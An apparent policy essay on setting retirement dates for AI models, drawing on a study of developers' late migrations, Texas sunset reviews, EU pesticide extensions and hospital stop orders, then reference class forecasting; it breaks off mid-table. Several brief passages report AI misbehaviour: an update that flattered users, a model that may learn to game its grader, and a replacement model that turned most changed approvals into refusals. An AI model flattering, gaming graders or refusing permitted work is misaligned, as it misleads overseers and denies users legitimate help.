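The best evidence on how people react to these dates comes from Kim's study of customers' code. Kim collected 22,555 commits (saved code changes) from 17,703 projects on GitHub between 2024 and 2026. He matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down. Two coders read a sample of 300 and judged only 62% to be moves away from a retired model. Many of the others only updated a list of models. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after, so Kim reweighted the results, which raised the share of late changes from 72% to the 82% given earlier (95% confidence interval 79–84%).

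The median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% came within three months. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Experience also made little difference. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of changes were late both the first time and afterwards, although those for later retirements came sooner after the shutdown. The sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

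With longer notice, a smaller share of changes came after the shutdown. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a tool for building applications on its models, the share was about 14%. For Anthropic retirements with 60 to 76 days' notice, it was between 79% and 97%. Kim's regression implies that each doubling of the notice period cut the odds of a change coming after the shutdown by 61–65%.

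That estimate is less precise than it looks. It draws on well over a thousand commits but only 13 retirements, and one of these, the Assistants API, had by far the longest notice and the fewest late changes. Among the 11 other retirements for which Kim lists both figures, longer notice is only weakly associated with fewer late changes (a rank correlation of about −0.3, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). One OpenAI preview model had six months' notice, yet 97% of changes were late. Leaving the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite code instead of changing a model's name, which may have made them plan ahead regardless of the notice.

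Kim also reports that in early March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. From February to July, developers made a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model, with a small dip after the postponement and no rush around the shutdown. After three of Anthropic's short-notice retirements, by contrast, weekly fixes rose to 25 times their earlier level. This fits the idea that people ignore a date they expect to move, but Kim acknowledges that Google may have shut the model down gradually or that these projects may have depended on it less. The date of the postponement is also uncertain, because Google's changelog already gives 1 June in an entry dated 18 February.

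The study covers only public commits whose messages name the retired model. GitHub's search limits cut off results from the busiest periods, which affected Gemini 2.0 Flash most. The study also counts developers as late if they stopped using a model in time but tidied up the code later.

Kim studied customers, not the provider's staff, who decide whether to renew a model. His results still matter for setting a sunset date, because the provider can move the date by renewing the model. If it might do so on the last day, customers have a reason to wait, and many will be unprepared if it does not.

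### Choosing the terms of a sunset date

The provider can avoid most of this problem by making the decision well before the withdrawal. In the running example, the company could set the end date 18 months after launch and require a decision by month 12. Staff then have a year of evidence, and customers get six months of firm notice. A year's notice would probably help customers more, but the company would have to decide at month 6, when it knows much less. For a model whose risks are poorly understood, an earlier decision may still be better despite the limited evidence. The provider can also use the service lives of earlier models to help choose how long to run the new one.

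One named person should make the decision, because each member of a committee can assume that somebody else will raise the subject. The team that built the model has reasons to keep it, and the staff who allocate computing capacity have reasons to withdraw it, so the decision-maker should come from neither group but hear from both. That person should sign a renewal or a withdrawal by month 12. Both options then require action, so omission bias favours neither. The automatic end date applies only if nobody signs.

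Renewing a model should require the same evidence as withdrawing it. If renewal takes a 40-page file and withdrawal takes nothing, a busy manager will let a good model expire. For the hypothetical model, the file needs a recent measurement of its harmful answers, the same measurement for the proposed replacement, and an estimate of the work customers still have to do. It should also have a place for objections about the model's welfare, including any reason to think continued use is bad for it, so that the decision-maker doesn't see only what the team can count.

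The company has to test the replacement on this model's conversations, since a newer model can behave quite differently. Ku and Siddiqui compared a Llama model with the replacement its host recommended, on 50 cases that each called for approval or refusal. The replacement reversed 19 decisions (38%), nearly always from approval to refusal. They made the comparison after the fact and ran the two models with different settings, so the exact figure means little. The company cannot leave the testing to customers, because only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's study mentioned any test suite.

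A renewal means that the company has reviewed the evidence and wants to keep the model for another term, while an extension gives it more time to carry out a withdrawal it has already decided on. One three-month extension, for an identifiable obstacle, is enough for most delays. Without a limit on extensions, the end date is in practice only the earliest date the model might be withdrawn. But a company that can never extend may cut users off because a replacement is two weeks late.

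The company must also decide what happens if the date arrives and nobody has signed a decision. If expiry only triggers a review, the model keeps running while people deliberate, and omission bias again favours keeping it. But if withdrawal is automatic, one missed meeting ends a service that handles 10 million conversations a month. The better default depends on what users would do if the model were withdrawn. If a tested replacement gives fewer harmful answers, the company can move users to it automatically. Otherwise, it can close the model to new customers, as Microsoft does after 12 months, and require a signed decision within 30 days. Closing the model to new customers discourages delay and can be reversed.

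### Triggers for retraining before the date

An end date does little for a model that needs retraining now. If the hypothetical team retrained after one month instead of waiting for the decision at month 12, and could roll back a failure within a week, it would prevent an expected 1.97 million harmful answers in the meantime. Retraining cannot happen by default, but the company can agree at launch on a measured level of harm that triggers it. At that level, the engineers would start retraining without asking for permission and release the result if it passed its tests, unless a named person stopped them in writing.

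If the team sets the trigger at 2% harmful answers, it must allow for its grader, which in the example wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If the grader also catches every harmful answer, a model with a true rate of 2% will score about 4%, and a model that gives no harmful answers will score 2%. A trigger set at a raw score of 2% would fire constantly, and staff would soon ignore it.

The sample must also be large enough to distinguish the model's reading from the reading at the trigger. The model's true rate of 3% gives a reading of 4.9%, only one percentage point above the trigger reading. With 1,000 graded conversations a week, chance can move the reading by about 1.3 points in either direction (a 95% margin), which is too much to tell the two readings apart reliably. With 10,000, the margin is about 0.4 points, which is small enough.

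A second trigger should cover rollback. If the corrected rate goes above 4% in any week after a retraining, the engineers restore the old version before discussing it. In the example, this limits a failed retraining to one bad week if the grader can detect the failure. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update, so the team should also read a sample of conversations for problems it did not think to measure. If the engineers used the grader in the retraining, they need a different one to judge the result, because the model may have learned to score well on the first.

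Running a one-week trial on a small share of users before every release delays the benefits of retraining. Retraining has a 90% chance of preventing 50,000 harmful answers a week, so a one-week delay means forgoing an expected reduction of 45,000. A failed retraining adds 75,000 harmful answers for every week it goes unnoticed in full service, or an expected 7,500 given its 10% probability. The trial is therefore worth the delay only if it would reveal a failure that would otherwise take more than six weeks to notice. It could still be worthwhile as protection against a rarer and much more serious failure, but somebody should name that failure before adding the delay.

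| Term | Setting for the hypothetical model |
|---|---|
| End date | 18 months after launch |
| Decision | Signed by month 12, to renew or to withdraw |
| Decision-maker | One named executive from outside the product and capacity teams |
| Evidence | Harmful answers from this model and its replacement, customers' remaining work, welfare objections |
| Extensions | One, of three months, for a named obstacle |
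| If nobody signs | Move users to a tested and safer replacement; if there is none, close to new customers and decide within 30 days |
| Retraining trigger | Corrected rate above 2% for two weeks running |
| Rollback trigger | Corrected rate above 4% in any week after retraining |

These numbers were chosen to suit the example and aren't a general standard. The most important step is for the company to write them down before launch, when nobody yet has to defend the model's record or admit that it needs replacing.

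### How sunset dates fail

The most likely failure is that renewal becomes routine. Staff copy last year's file, the executive signs it, and the procedure adds paperwork without changing any decision. One way to check for this is to see whether the company wrote down in advance what would make it refuse renewal. A long run of renewals is weaker evidence, since every renewal may have been justified. For the hypothetical model, the company could rule out renewal if the corrected rate is above 2% at month 12, unless the executive explains the exception in writing. Laws and licences that expire by default face the same problem and have a much longer track record.

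The deadline can also arrive before a replacement is ready. Before Gemini 2.5's original end date of June 2026, a customer wrote in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, that the available successors were still in preview. Another wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that it had to process its data in Canada, where no recommended replacement seemed to run. Customers in *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models* wanted more time because the newer models cost more. Google's postponements may therefore have been good decisions, even though they made its dates less credible.

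Fixing an end date at launch always carries the risk that some users will have no suitable replacement when the date arrives. Microsoft chooses a replacement only in the last few months, because an earlier choice might no longer be the best one available. It therefore sets the end date more than a year before it knows what customers will move to. A company can reduce the risk by checking, at the decision date, whether each main group of users has a replacement that is available in its region and acceptable in price and quality. If one group has none, the company can extend the model's availability for that group alone.

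A sunset date can also retire a model that is still the best choice. Suppose the hypothetical team has retrained its model so that only 1% of its answers are harmful, compared with 2% for the successor. If nobody signs the renewal and all the users move to the successor, they will receive 100,000 more harmful answers a month. The company should keep the old weights and the means to serve them, so that it can reverse the mistake in days. It should also monitor customers' software after the shutdown. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations that Kim's coders examined, the application hid the failure from its users, and one program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A health service that failed in this way could do more harm than the retired model.

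A model may remain available after one company withdraws it, because hosts retire models on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 on its own service on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud planned to offer it until 23 August. A developer that wants an end date to stop harm has to write that date into its agreements with every host.

If the weights are open, meaning that anyone can download them, no such agreement is enough. In July 2026 Google Cloud announced that it would stop serving 16 open models in October, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but anyone with a copy can still run them. The developer of an open model can publish a retrained version and set a date to stop issuing corrections, but it cannot make users install the new version or stop using the old one. It therefore has to decide before release whether it could accept people using the model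 indefinitely.

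## What happens when laws, approvals and medical orders expire by default

Nobody has run a trial of sunset dates on AI models, so the best evidence comes from governments and hospitals. For years, some of them have let agencies, regulations, product approvals and medical orders expire by default, and a few have measured the results.

| What expires | When | Who can keep it going | How |
|---|---|---|---|
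| A Texas state agency | On its sunset date | The state legislature | Passing a law |
| An Australian regulation | After 10 years | The government body responsible for it | Remaking it or getting a postponement |
| EU approval of a pesticide ingredient | After 10 to 15 years | The European Commission | Renewing it, or extending it while a review is unfinished |
| A hospital order for a urinary catheter | After 48 hours, in one large trial | The medical team | Acting before the order lapses |
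| A hospital order for an antibiotic | Usually after 2 to 7 days | The prescriber | Writing a new order |

Many renewals are justified, so the renewal rate matters less than whether the expiry date changed any decisions and whether the results were better.

### Texas agencies

Texas created its Sunset Advisory Commission in 1977 to review state agencies before their sunset dates, when an agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. According to the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, Texas was the second state to set up such a body, and states typically passed sunset laws because their budgets were growing.

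The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (equal to 7% of reviews) and abolished another 54 (9%) but moved or merged their work. About five reviews in six therefore left the agency in place. Outright abolitions had reached 37 by about 2013, so the state has abolished only five more since. The totals don't show whether this is because the early reviews removed the obvious candidates or because renewal has become more routine.

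The pattern was similar in the 2007 session alone. The legislature continued 14 agencies, abolished one, and abolished another while transferring its functions, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007). It extended one more agency for two years so that the commission could keep evaluating it.

The commission estimates that its work has returned $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. An earlier calculation, for 1982 to 2013, found a return of about $25 per dollar, based on $945.6 million in savings and revenue and $37.2 million in costs. That calculation relied on fiscal notes, which estimate what a bill will cost or save before anyone can observe its effects. Nobody knows which agencies the legislature would have cut without a sunset law, either. The 2007 legislation was expected to bring in just over $447,000 in the following two years.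 Reviews cost an average of $1.2 million a year from 1982 to 2013, so that amount would cover about a fifth of a typical two-year cost, though the savings would cover more if they continued for much longer.

Legislators can also reach a deadline without making a decision. In 2009 the bill to continue the Texas Department of Transportation failed, and legislators had to hold a special session to keep the department, which the state could hardly do without. The threat of closure is meant to make legislators examine an agency, but closure would be a poor default if they did not.

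Because legislators feel they have to pass these bills, other people try to attach measures to them. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that wants the process to focus on shrinking government, complains that special interests have used it to enlarge government instead. The foundation recommends repealing the provisions that make the bills "must pass". The commission itself notes that several of the 2007 bills went beyond removing duplication and waste to address larger policy questions.

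This suggests that counting abolitions misses part of the effect, since a review can change an agency without abolishing it. An AI company could likewise use renewal to require changes to a model. In the running example, the executive could renew the model for a year on condition that the engineers retrain it within a month. That would partly make up for the fact that retraining, unlike withdrawal, cannot happen by default. But the product team could also use the renewal to get something unrelated, such as a larger share of the company's computing capacity.

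### Australian regulations

Australia applies expiry to rules instead of organisations. Many of its legislative instruments (regulations and similar rules made under an act of parliament) are repealed automatically after 10 years. Stephen Argument's *Recent Developments in the Regime for Sunsetting of Commonwealth Delegated Legislation* traces the idea to four Australian states that adopted it from the 1980s onwards. The national parliament followed in 2003 and chose a longer period than the states had.

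The Australian Attorney-General's Department tells government bodies to review whether each instrument is still needed and fit for purpose, and then to repeal it, remake it or seek to postpone its expiry. The body that administers a rule therefore judges its own work, much as an AI developer would. It is harder to establish how often these bodies choose each option than it is in Texas, so the Australian scheme is more useful as a guide to timing than as evidence that expiry changes decisions.

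Two features of the timing are worth copying. The Attorney-General must give both houses of parliament a list of the instruments due to expire on each date. The list is due on the first sitting day within the 18 months before that date, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*. This makes it harder for officials to let a date pass unnoticed. Instruments also expire in batches every six months, which lets departments plan the work. But a department with many instruments due at once may remake most of them with little thought. Large numbers began to expire in April 2015.

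An AI developer that launched several models in one quarter would face the same problem 18 months later. It could stagger the decision dates, or review the models with the worst record of harm first.

### Pesticide approvals in the European Union

EU approvals of pesticide ingredients run for a fixed term set in law, but the end date doesn't always take effect. The European Commission has to extend an approval if the manufacturer has applied for renewal and the review runs late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control. This avoids punishing the manufacturer for a regulator's delay, but it changes the default, because an unfinished review now keeps the product on sale.

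Many reviews run up to 10 years late, the campaign group PAN Europe reports in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*. Campaign groups later challenged some of the extensions in court, including the fifth for the fungicide boscalid, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*. Another fungicide, dimoxystrobin, received its seventh extension in 2021, through a regulation that covered a whole series of substances. When the Commission decided on dimoxystrobin in 2023, it refused renewal.

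The dimoxystrobin case is the clearest sign here that routine extension can do harm, because the eventual decision went against the product. Farmers had been able to use it for years after its first approval should have ended, 10 years by PAN Europe's count. PAN Europe campaigns against pesticides and chose an example that suits its case, so we can't infer from this one refusal how many other extended substances would also have failed a prompt review.

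Campaign groups took the Commission to court after it declined to reconsider its extensions. On 19 November 2025 the EU's General Court decided *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025) on boscalid, *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025) on the weedkiller glyphosate, and a third case on dimoxystrobin. It held that an extension is provisional and exceptional. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, an extension must last only as long as the review needs, "neither more nor less". The Commission had been granting short extensions and repeating them when necessary. The judges found this unlawful and said the Commission should have calculated one longer period from the circumstances of the case. The Commission must also check, objectively and concretely, what part the manufacturer played in the delay.

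One long extension can be better than several short ones. An official who grants a short extension never has to estimate how long the review will take, and can put off the same question again a few months later. Having to justify three years at once makes the official more likely to notice that the review has stalled. However, a long extension also removes the deadlines in between.

The ruling came about two years after dimoxystrobin had lost its approval. PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026) explains that the judges decided the case anyway to prevent the alleged unlawfulness from recurring. The group says the Commission has since kept proposing extensions for many substances, including some that the EU's food safety agency has identified as hormone disruptors. Even an enforceable rule against automatic extension may therefore change little if reviewers still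 lack the time to finish their work.

### Catheter orders in hospitals

Hospitals provide stronger evidence because researchers can compare patients whose orders expire with those whose orders do not. A urinary catheter normally stays in until somebody orders its removal, and leaving it in too long can cause an infection.

In a trial at three Ontario hospitals, researchers randomly assigned 692 patients with catheters to usual care or to a prewritten order to remove the catheter if the patient no longer met specified criteria. Patients with the order spent 1.69 fewer days with an unnecessary catheter (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.15) and 1.34 fewer days with any catheter. Of the patients with the order, 8.6% needed a catheter put back, compared with 7.0% under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

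The trial did not show that the order reduced infections. About 19% of patients with the order and 20% of those without it had one, and the results were compatible with either a fall or a rise of a third. *Automatic stop orders reduced duration of indwelling urinary catheterisation in hospital*, a commentary on the trial, leaves the infection rates out of its abstract because researchers had these data for fewer than 80% of the patients. The order clearly changed what staff did, but its benefit to patients is less certain. Similarly, a company might withdraw more AI models on time without reducing the harm that users suffer.

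Pooled results look better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis* (2010) combined 14 studies of reminders and stop orders and found 52% fewer infections per day of catheter use, with no clear increase in reinsertions. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, a set of recommendations updated in 2022, cites a 53% reduction. Both figures combine stop orders, which change the default, with reminders, which only tell staff that a catheter is still in place.

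A doctor who has forgotten about a catheter isn't showing omission bias, and a reminder should be enough. Expiry would have an advantage over reminders if doctors knew about the catheter and were still reluctant to remove it. The 2010 review doesn't establish whether it does. Stop orders shortened catheter use by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.001). Reminders shortened it by 1.54, but their results were so inconsistent that chance could not be ruled out (p = 0.071). The lower p-value for stop orders doesn't mean they work better.

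Youngerman, Salmasian and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing indwelling urinary catheter use*, followed a New York hospital system from 2011 to 2015 as it introduced training, then electronic tracking, then an alert, and finally catheter orders that expired automatically. Infections fell from 9.06 to 1.65 per 10,000 patient days. But the hospitals introduced expiry together with a requirement to consider alternatives and give a reason for the catheter, so the study can't isolate the effect of expiry.

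Infections per patient day fell by 82%, but catheter days fell by only 28%, so reduced catheter use can't explain most of the improvement. Infections per catheter day therefore fell by about 75%, perhaps because staff inserted or cared for catheters better, or because hospitals changed how they counted infections.

A much larger trial could settle some of this. Columbia University's registry entry, *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, describes a completed trial with 79,369 patients. The trial compared two kinds of catheter order: one expired after 48 hours unless someone acted, and the other had no end date. The university does not appear to have published the results. They would show only the combined effect of expiry and a warning, because staff in the first group also saw an alert when an order was about to lapse.

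### Antibiotic orders, and treatment stopped by mistake

Expiry has also shortened antibiotic treatment, at least at first. *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment* (Oliver, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) compared 167 patients treated before an American community hospital reintroduced a four-day limit with 195 treated afterwards. Median treatment time fell from 6.2 days to 5 (p = 0.02). The researchers found no safety concerns, but the policy exempted many serious infections, and 362 patients are too few to reveal a rare harm. The study covered only two weeks before the change and two weeks after.

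Dash, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied the lasting effect of automatic expiry in *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy*. In June 2017, the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto set orders for two powerful antibiotics, vancomycin and meropenem, to expire after 72 hours. The share of courses that ran longer than 72 hours fell from 44% to 38%, but the improvement did not last. From 2018 to 2024, 63% of meropenem courses and 35% of vancomycin courses ran past the limit.

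When the researchers checked two of those years, they classed about 90% of the long courses as appropriate, which suggests that doctors were not simply renewing orders out of habit. If that classification is right, there was little unnecessary treatment left for a stop date to prevent. But the standard was generous, because it counted a long course as appropriate if specialists in infections or antibiotic use had approved it, even if tests had not found a resistant organism. Specialists who approved courses too readily would therefore have raised the share classed as appropriate.

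The main danger when medical orders expire by default is that treatment stops by mistake. ISMP Canada (2000), which works to prevent medication errors, described a patient with chest pain who was waiting for heart surgery. A seven-day limit ended the patient's prescription for enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Staff were busy, some did not know about the policy, and the stop date fell on a weekend. Follow-up checks caught the error, and the patient restarted the drug after 24 hours, unharmed. ISMP Canada suggested that doctors state the intended length of treatment in the order, and that hospitals consider letting pharmacists extend or remove stop dates for specified conditions.

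Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders*, cite a 1991 report on a hospital where six antibiotic treatments ended by mistake in one year. Four of the patients stayed in hospital longer, and the mistake may have contributed to one death.

Dutcher and colleagues tried to prevent such errors at three Philadelphia hospitals where antibiotic orders expired after seven days. Pharmacists reviewed every order just after it expired and warned the medical team if the doctor's notes suggested that treatment should have continued. They gave 401 warnings in 13 months, and the team ordered the drug again in 295 cases (74%). For the most dangerous infections, such as sepsis, teams did so after 52 of 59 warnings. Each warning took 5 to 10 minutes, for a total of 33 to 67 hours.

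The hospitals also had a 90-day option for patients who needed long-term treatment, but doctors had rarely used it. Staff began encouraging doctors to use it. Missed doses of one preventive antibiotic fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. The study had no control group. It also counted every gap in treatment as a mistake, so it probably overstates how common these mistakes were.

*Stop in Time*, a review of antibiotic use in newborns, describes a unit where treatment ended after a set dose, without an alert to anyone, unless a doctor wrote an entirely new order. Babies received less antibiotic in their first week, with no increase in adverse events. The policy depended on early infection being rare among these babies.

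### When expiry is the better default

The newborn unit and the Texas transport department had the same kind of default, but it suited only the first. To express the difference, let *q* be the share of expiring cases that should end, *K* the harm from wrongly keeping one, and *S* the harm from wrongly stopping one. If people are equally likely to overlook cases that should end and cases that should continue, expiry does less harm than continuation when *qK* is greater than (1 − *q*)*S*.

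If the Texas legislature has judged correctly, about 7% of reviews should end in outright abolition, and expiry is the better default only if wrongly keeping an agency is more than 13 times as harmful as wrongly closing one. In the newborn unit *q* was high, so expiry could be the better default even if a missed infection did far more harm than an unnecessary dose. For an AI company that expects to withdraw a quarter of its models at 18 months, expiry is better only if wrongly keeping a model does more than three times as much harm as wrongly withdrawing one. Any harm to the model itself also counts, and could increase either *K* or *S*.

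However, people are more likely to overlook the mistake of keeping a harmful model than the mistake of withdrawing a useful one. Customers who lose a useful model will usually complain within hours, whereas users who receive bad health advice may never discover that it was bad. That makes expiry more attractive than the formula implies. Mistakes after expiry are also easier to correct, provided that someone monitors the complaints.

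The harm from a mistaken expiry depends on how quickly the company corrects it. If the retrained hypothetical model expires because nobody signs its renewal, its successor gives 100,000 extra harmful answers a month. If a member of staff checks each expiry, as the Philadelphia pharmacists did, and restores the model after 24 hours, the successor gives only about 3,300.

The effort renewal takes also affects the result. In the newborn unit, a doctor had to write a new order for each baby. The European Commission could extend many pesticide approvals in one regulation, before finishing its review of any of them. A developer that can renew ten models with one signature will probably examine each less carefully than if it had to justify them separately. But the Philadelphia errors show that a demanding renewal process can end something useful, particularly where one short limit applies to every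 case. A model in a hospital's software may need a longer term than one in an experimental chat product.

### What an AI developer can take from these cases

None of the cases was quite like a developer that sets its own end date, reviews its own model and grants its own extensions. The Texas legislature decides whether to keep agencies that it doesn't run. Pharmacists can question a doctor's decision, and judges could overrule the European Commission, although only after several years. Australia comes closest, because government bodies there review their own rules, but only after parliament has seen the list of rules due to expire. A developer could do something similar by publishing its decision dates and the reason for every extension, so that customers and critics could see when it postponed a decision.

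The pesticide ruling suggests a change to the terms proposed for the hypothetical model, which allowed one extension of three months. If testing the replacement will take five months, it would be better to grant five at once, with a written estimate, than to grant three and be tempted to break the limit of one extension. The company has to be strict about the estimate, because if the successor gives harmful answers in 1% of conversations and the old model in 3%, each extra month means 200,000 more harmful answers. It should also record who caused the delay, so that a product team can't keep its model running by putting off tests of the replacement.

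Withdrawing an AI model affects all its users at once, unlike a hospital stop order, which affects one patient at a time. The company can make the change more gradual by moving a small share of conversations to the replacement several weeks early, and it should not schedule the final switch just before a weekend or holiday.

A developer would also find it hard to learn from its own record. If each review had a 7% chance of ending in withdrawal, the rate of outright abolition in Texas, and the reviews were independent, a developer that reviewed ten models would have a 48% chance of renewing all of them. Ten renewals in a row would therefore be poor evidence that the process had become routine. The developer could learn more by asking the executive to write down a provisional decision before reading the evidence, then counting how often the review changed that decision or added a condition.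 It would need to keep counting for years, since the drop in long antibiotic courses in Toronto looked real for the first six months.

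## Estimating from comparable past cases

Decisions to renew or withdraw a model rely on forecasts. In the running example, the most important forecast is the engineers' estimate of a 10% chance that retraining backfires, which they reached by thinking about their own model. To take the outside view, they would ask how often retraining has backfired for other teams. Road and railway planners have used this method for two decades, and researchers have measured the results. AI developers have far fewer cases to draw on, but they may need only a rough estimate.

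### How the method works

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases. They traced two errors to this habit. Forecasts are too optimistic because people base them on their own plans (the inside view), and choices about risk are too cautious because people judge each gamble separately and overlook how good and bad results even out over many gambles.

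A company could make both errors about retraining if its engineers underestimate the chance of failure and its managers refuse a risk that would be worth taking across many models. If the 10% figure is right, a single retraining has a 10% chance of leaving users worse off. But if the company retrains 20 models like this one, users as a whole are worse off only if more than eight attempts fail. The chance of that is below 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but they might not be, for example if the same faulty grader approved all 20 models.

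An extract in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* explains how Kahneman saw an example of the inside view in 1976, while helping to develop an Israeli school curriculum on judgement and decision making. In Flyvbjerg's retelling (*From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, 2006), team members wrote down how long they needed to finish, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar projects. He said that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. He had known these facts when he made his first estimate but hadn't used them. The team carried on despite hearing them and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

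Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed a systematic version called reference class forecasting. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference class that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. Twenty to thirty cases are usually enough to start.
2. Collect the outcome of every case in the class, including the failures, and work out how often each outcome occurred.
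3. Place the present case in that distribution. Without evidence that it is unusual, treat it as a typical member.
4. Adjust the result only for stated reasons, backed by evidence.

Optimism can return in the last step. Flyvbjerg would let planners assume a smaller overrun than the class suggests only if they can show that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors. Similarly, the hypothetical team should lower its estimated failure rate on account of a new test suite only if it can show that the suite catches failures that older tests missed.

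### The record in large projects

Flyvbjerg found that, on average, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more and roads 20% more, after adjusting for inflation. New railways carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He argues that if planners had merely lacked good data, their errors would have averaged near zero and shrunk as methods improved. He blames optimism bias, the tendency to expect better results than experience warrants, and strategic misrepresentation, deliberately understating costs to win funding.

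In 2004 the British transport ministry began to require "uplifts", percentages that planners add to their cost estimates. For a motorway, planners would add 15% for an even chance of staying within budget, or 32% for an 80% chance. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects, which holds Flyvbjerg's data, revised the figures for the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020).

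| Project type | Projects in 2004 | Median overrun | Overrun that one in five exceeded | Projects in 2020 | Median overrun | Overrun that one in five exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

With more data, the median for rail fell by half while the figure for bad overruns hardly changed. For roads the opposite happened. Even a class of 172 projects can therefore give a poor idea of how large overruns might get. The 2020 data also include 5,303 IT projects, with a median overrun of zero but an average of 42%, because a minority went far over budget. A team that looks only at the median, or only at the average, will miss this risk.

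Planners can also apply the method superficially and avoid its conclusion. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, examined how the city's planners had forecast the cost of its tram. The planners could have used data on 46 rail projects. Instead they classed the tram as standard civil engineering and relied on a study with only three projects in that category, all roads. This gave an uplift of 44%, which they cut to 24% because they said they were managing risks better. By 2007 they had dropped the uplift and relied on a simulation built from their own list of risks. They concluded that a 15% allowance gave them a 90% chance of staying within budget, whereas the rail data suggested they needed an allowance of about 70% for the same chance. The actual overrun was 52%, which was not unusual for a railway. Flyvbjerg had helped compile the rail data, so he was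 not a neutral judge, but the final cost supports his criticism.

In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examined whether estimating from comparable past cases reduced overruns. The average overrun was 38% in an earlier British study of 50 public projects, and 5% among 39 transport projects approved after Britain adopted the method. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American planners, who did not use the method, aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of their 68 projects stayed within budget.

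These comparisons probably overstate the method's benefit. The earlier British study was not limited to transport, and Park counted only completed projects. An uplift also raises the budget, so it reduces overruns even if the project costs just as much. It might even raise the cost, since contractors may spend a reserve simply because it is there, as Flyvbjerg acknowledges. Reference class forecasting may have corrected the average error without making individual projects much easier to predict. British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and they were more scattered than the American ones (a standard deviation of 40 percentage points against 27).

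### Whether the method or the incentives did the work

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how well the method works when people understate costs on purpose. In 2006 Flyvbjerg thought its potential was low in such cases, because a city that gave an honest estimate would lose funding to cities that did not. He wanted independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that the method also works against deliberate understatement, as long as an independent agency checks the forecast, because it relies on real outcomes rather than the planners' own estimates. By then Flyvbjerg had moved closer to this view. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) argued that the method helps whether the main problem is honest error or deception.

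Park believes the British results support Kahneman. But the Treasury had also let planners know that future funding would depend on valid corrections for optimism, so Britain changed both the method and the incentives. The results cannot show which change mattered more. Kahneman's own condition, an independent check, also partly changes incentives.

An AI company can both use the method and have somebody outside the product team select the cases. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011) likewise recommend in *Before You Make That Big Decision* that the people who check a proposal for bias be completely independent of the team that made it.

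Other researchers doubt that bias is the main cause of overruns. Peter Love and others attribute overruns to complexity and ordinary error, and suggest that estimating in groups may reduce individual optimism. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes their work and reviews 61 articles, finding mostly favourable but mixed results for the method. In a long study of one Danish project, the method did not improve the cost estimates. In Iceland, road planners' existing forecasts were accurate enough that they had little to gain from it. Some sponsors may also start with a lower estimate because they know somebody will add an uplift.

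One study in the review covered 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. It found that the method would have prevented some loss-making dams but also some that were worth building. Similarly, if an AI team's reference class exaggerates how often retraining fails, the team may leave a harmful model alone, as omission bias already inclines it to do.

### How long past models stayed in service

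Anthropic's list of retired models provides a small reference class. Eleven of the models have a date in their names, and the table below shows the time from that date to retirement. The list does not give launch dates, and some models launched later than the date in their names. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 has 1 October 2025 in its name but will not be retired before 15 October 2026, which suggests that it launched two weeks after the date in its name. Some of the service lives in the table may therefore be slightly too long.

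| Model | Date in name | Retired | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 29 February 2024 | 21 July 2025 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June) | 20 June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 16 |
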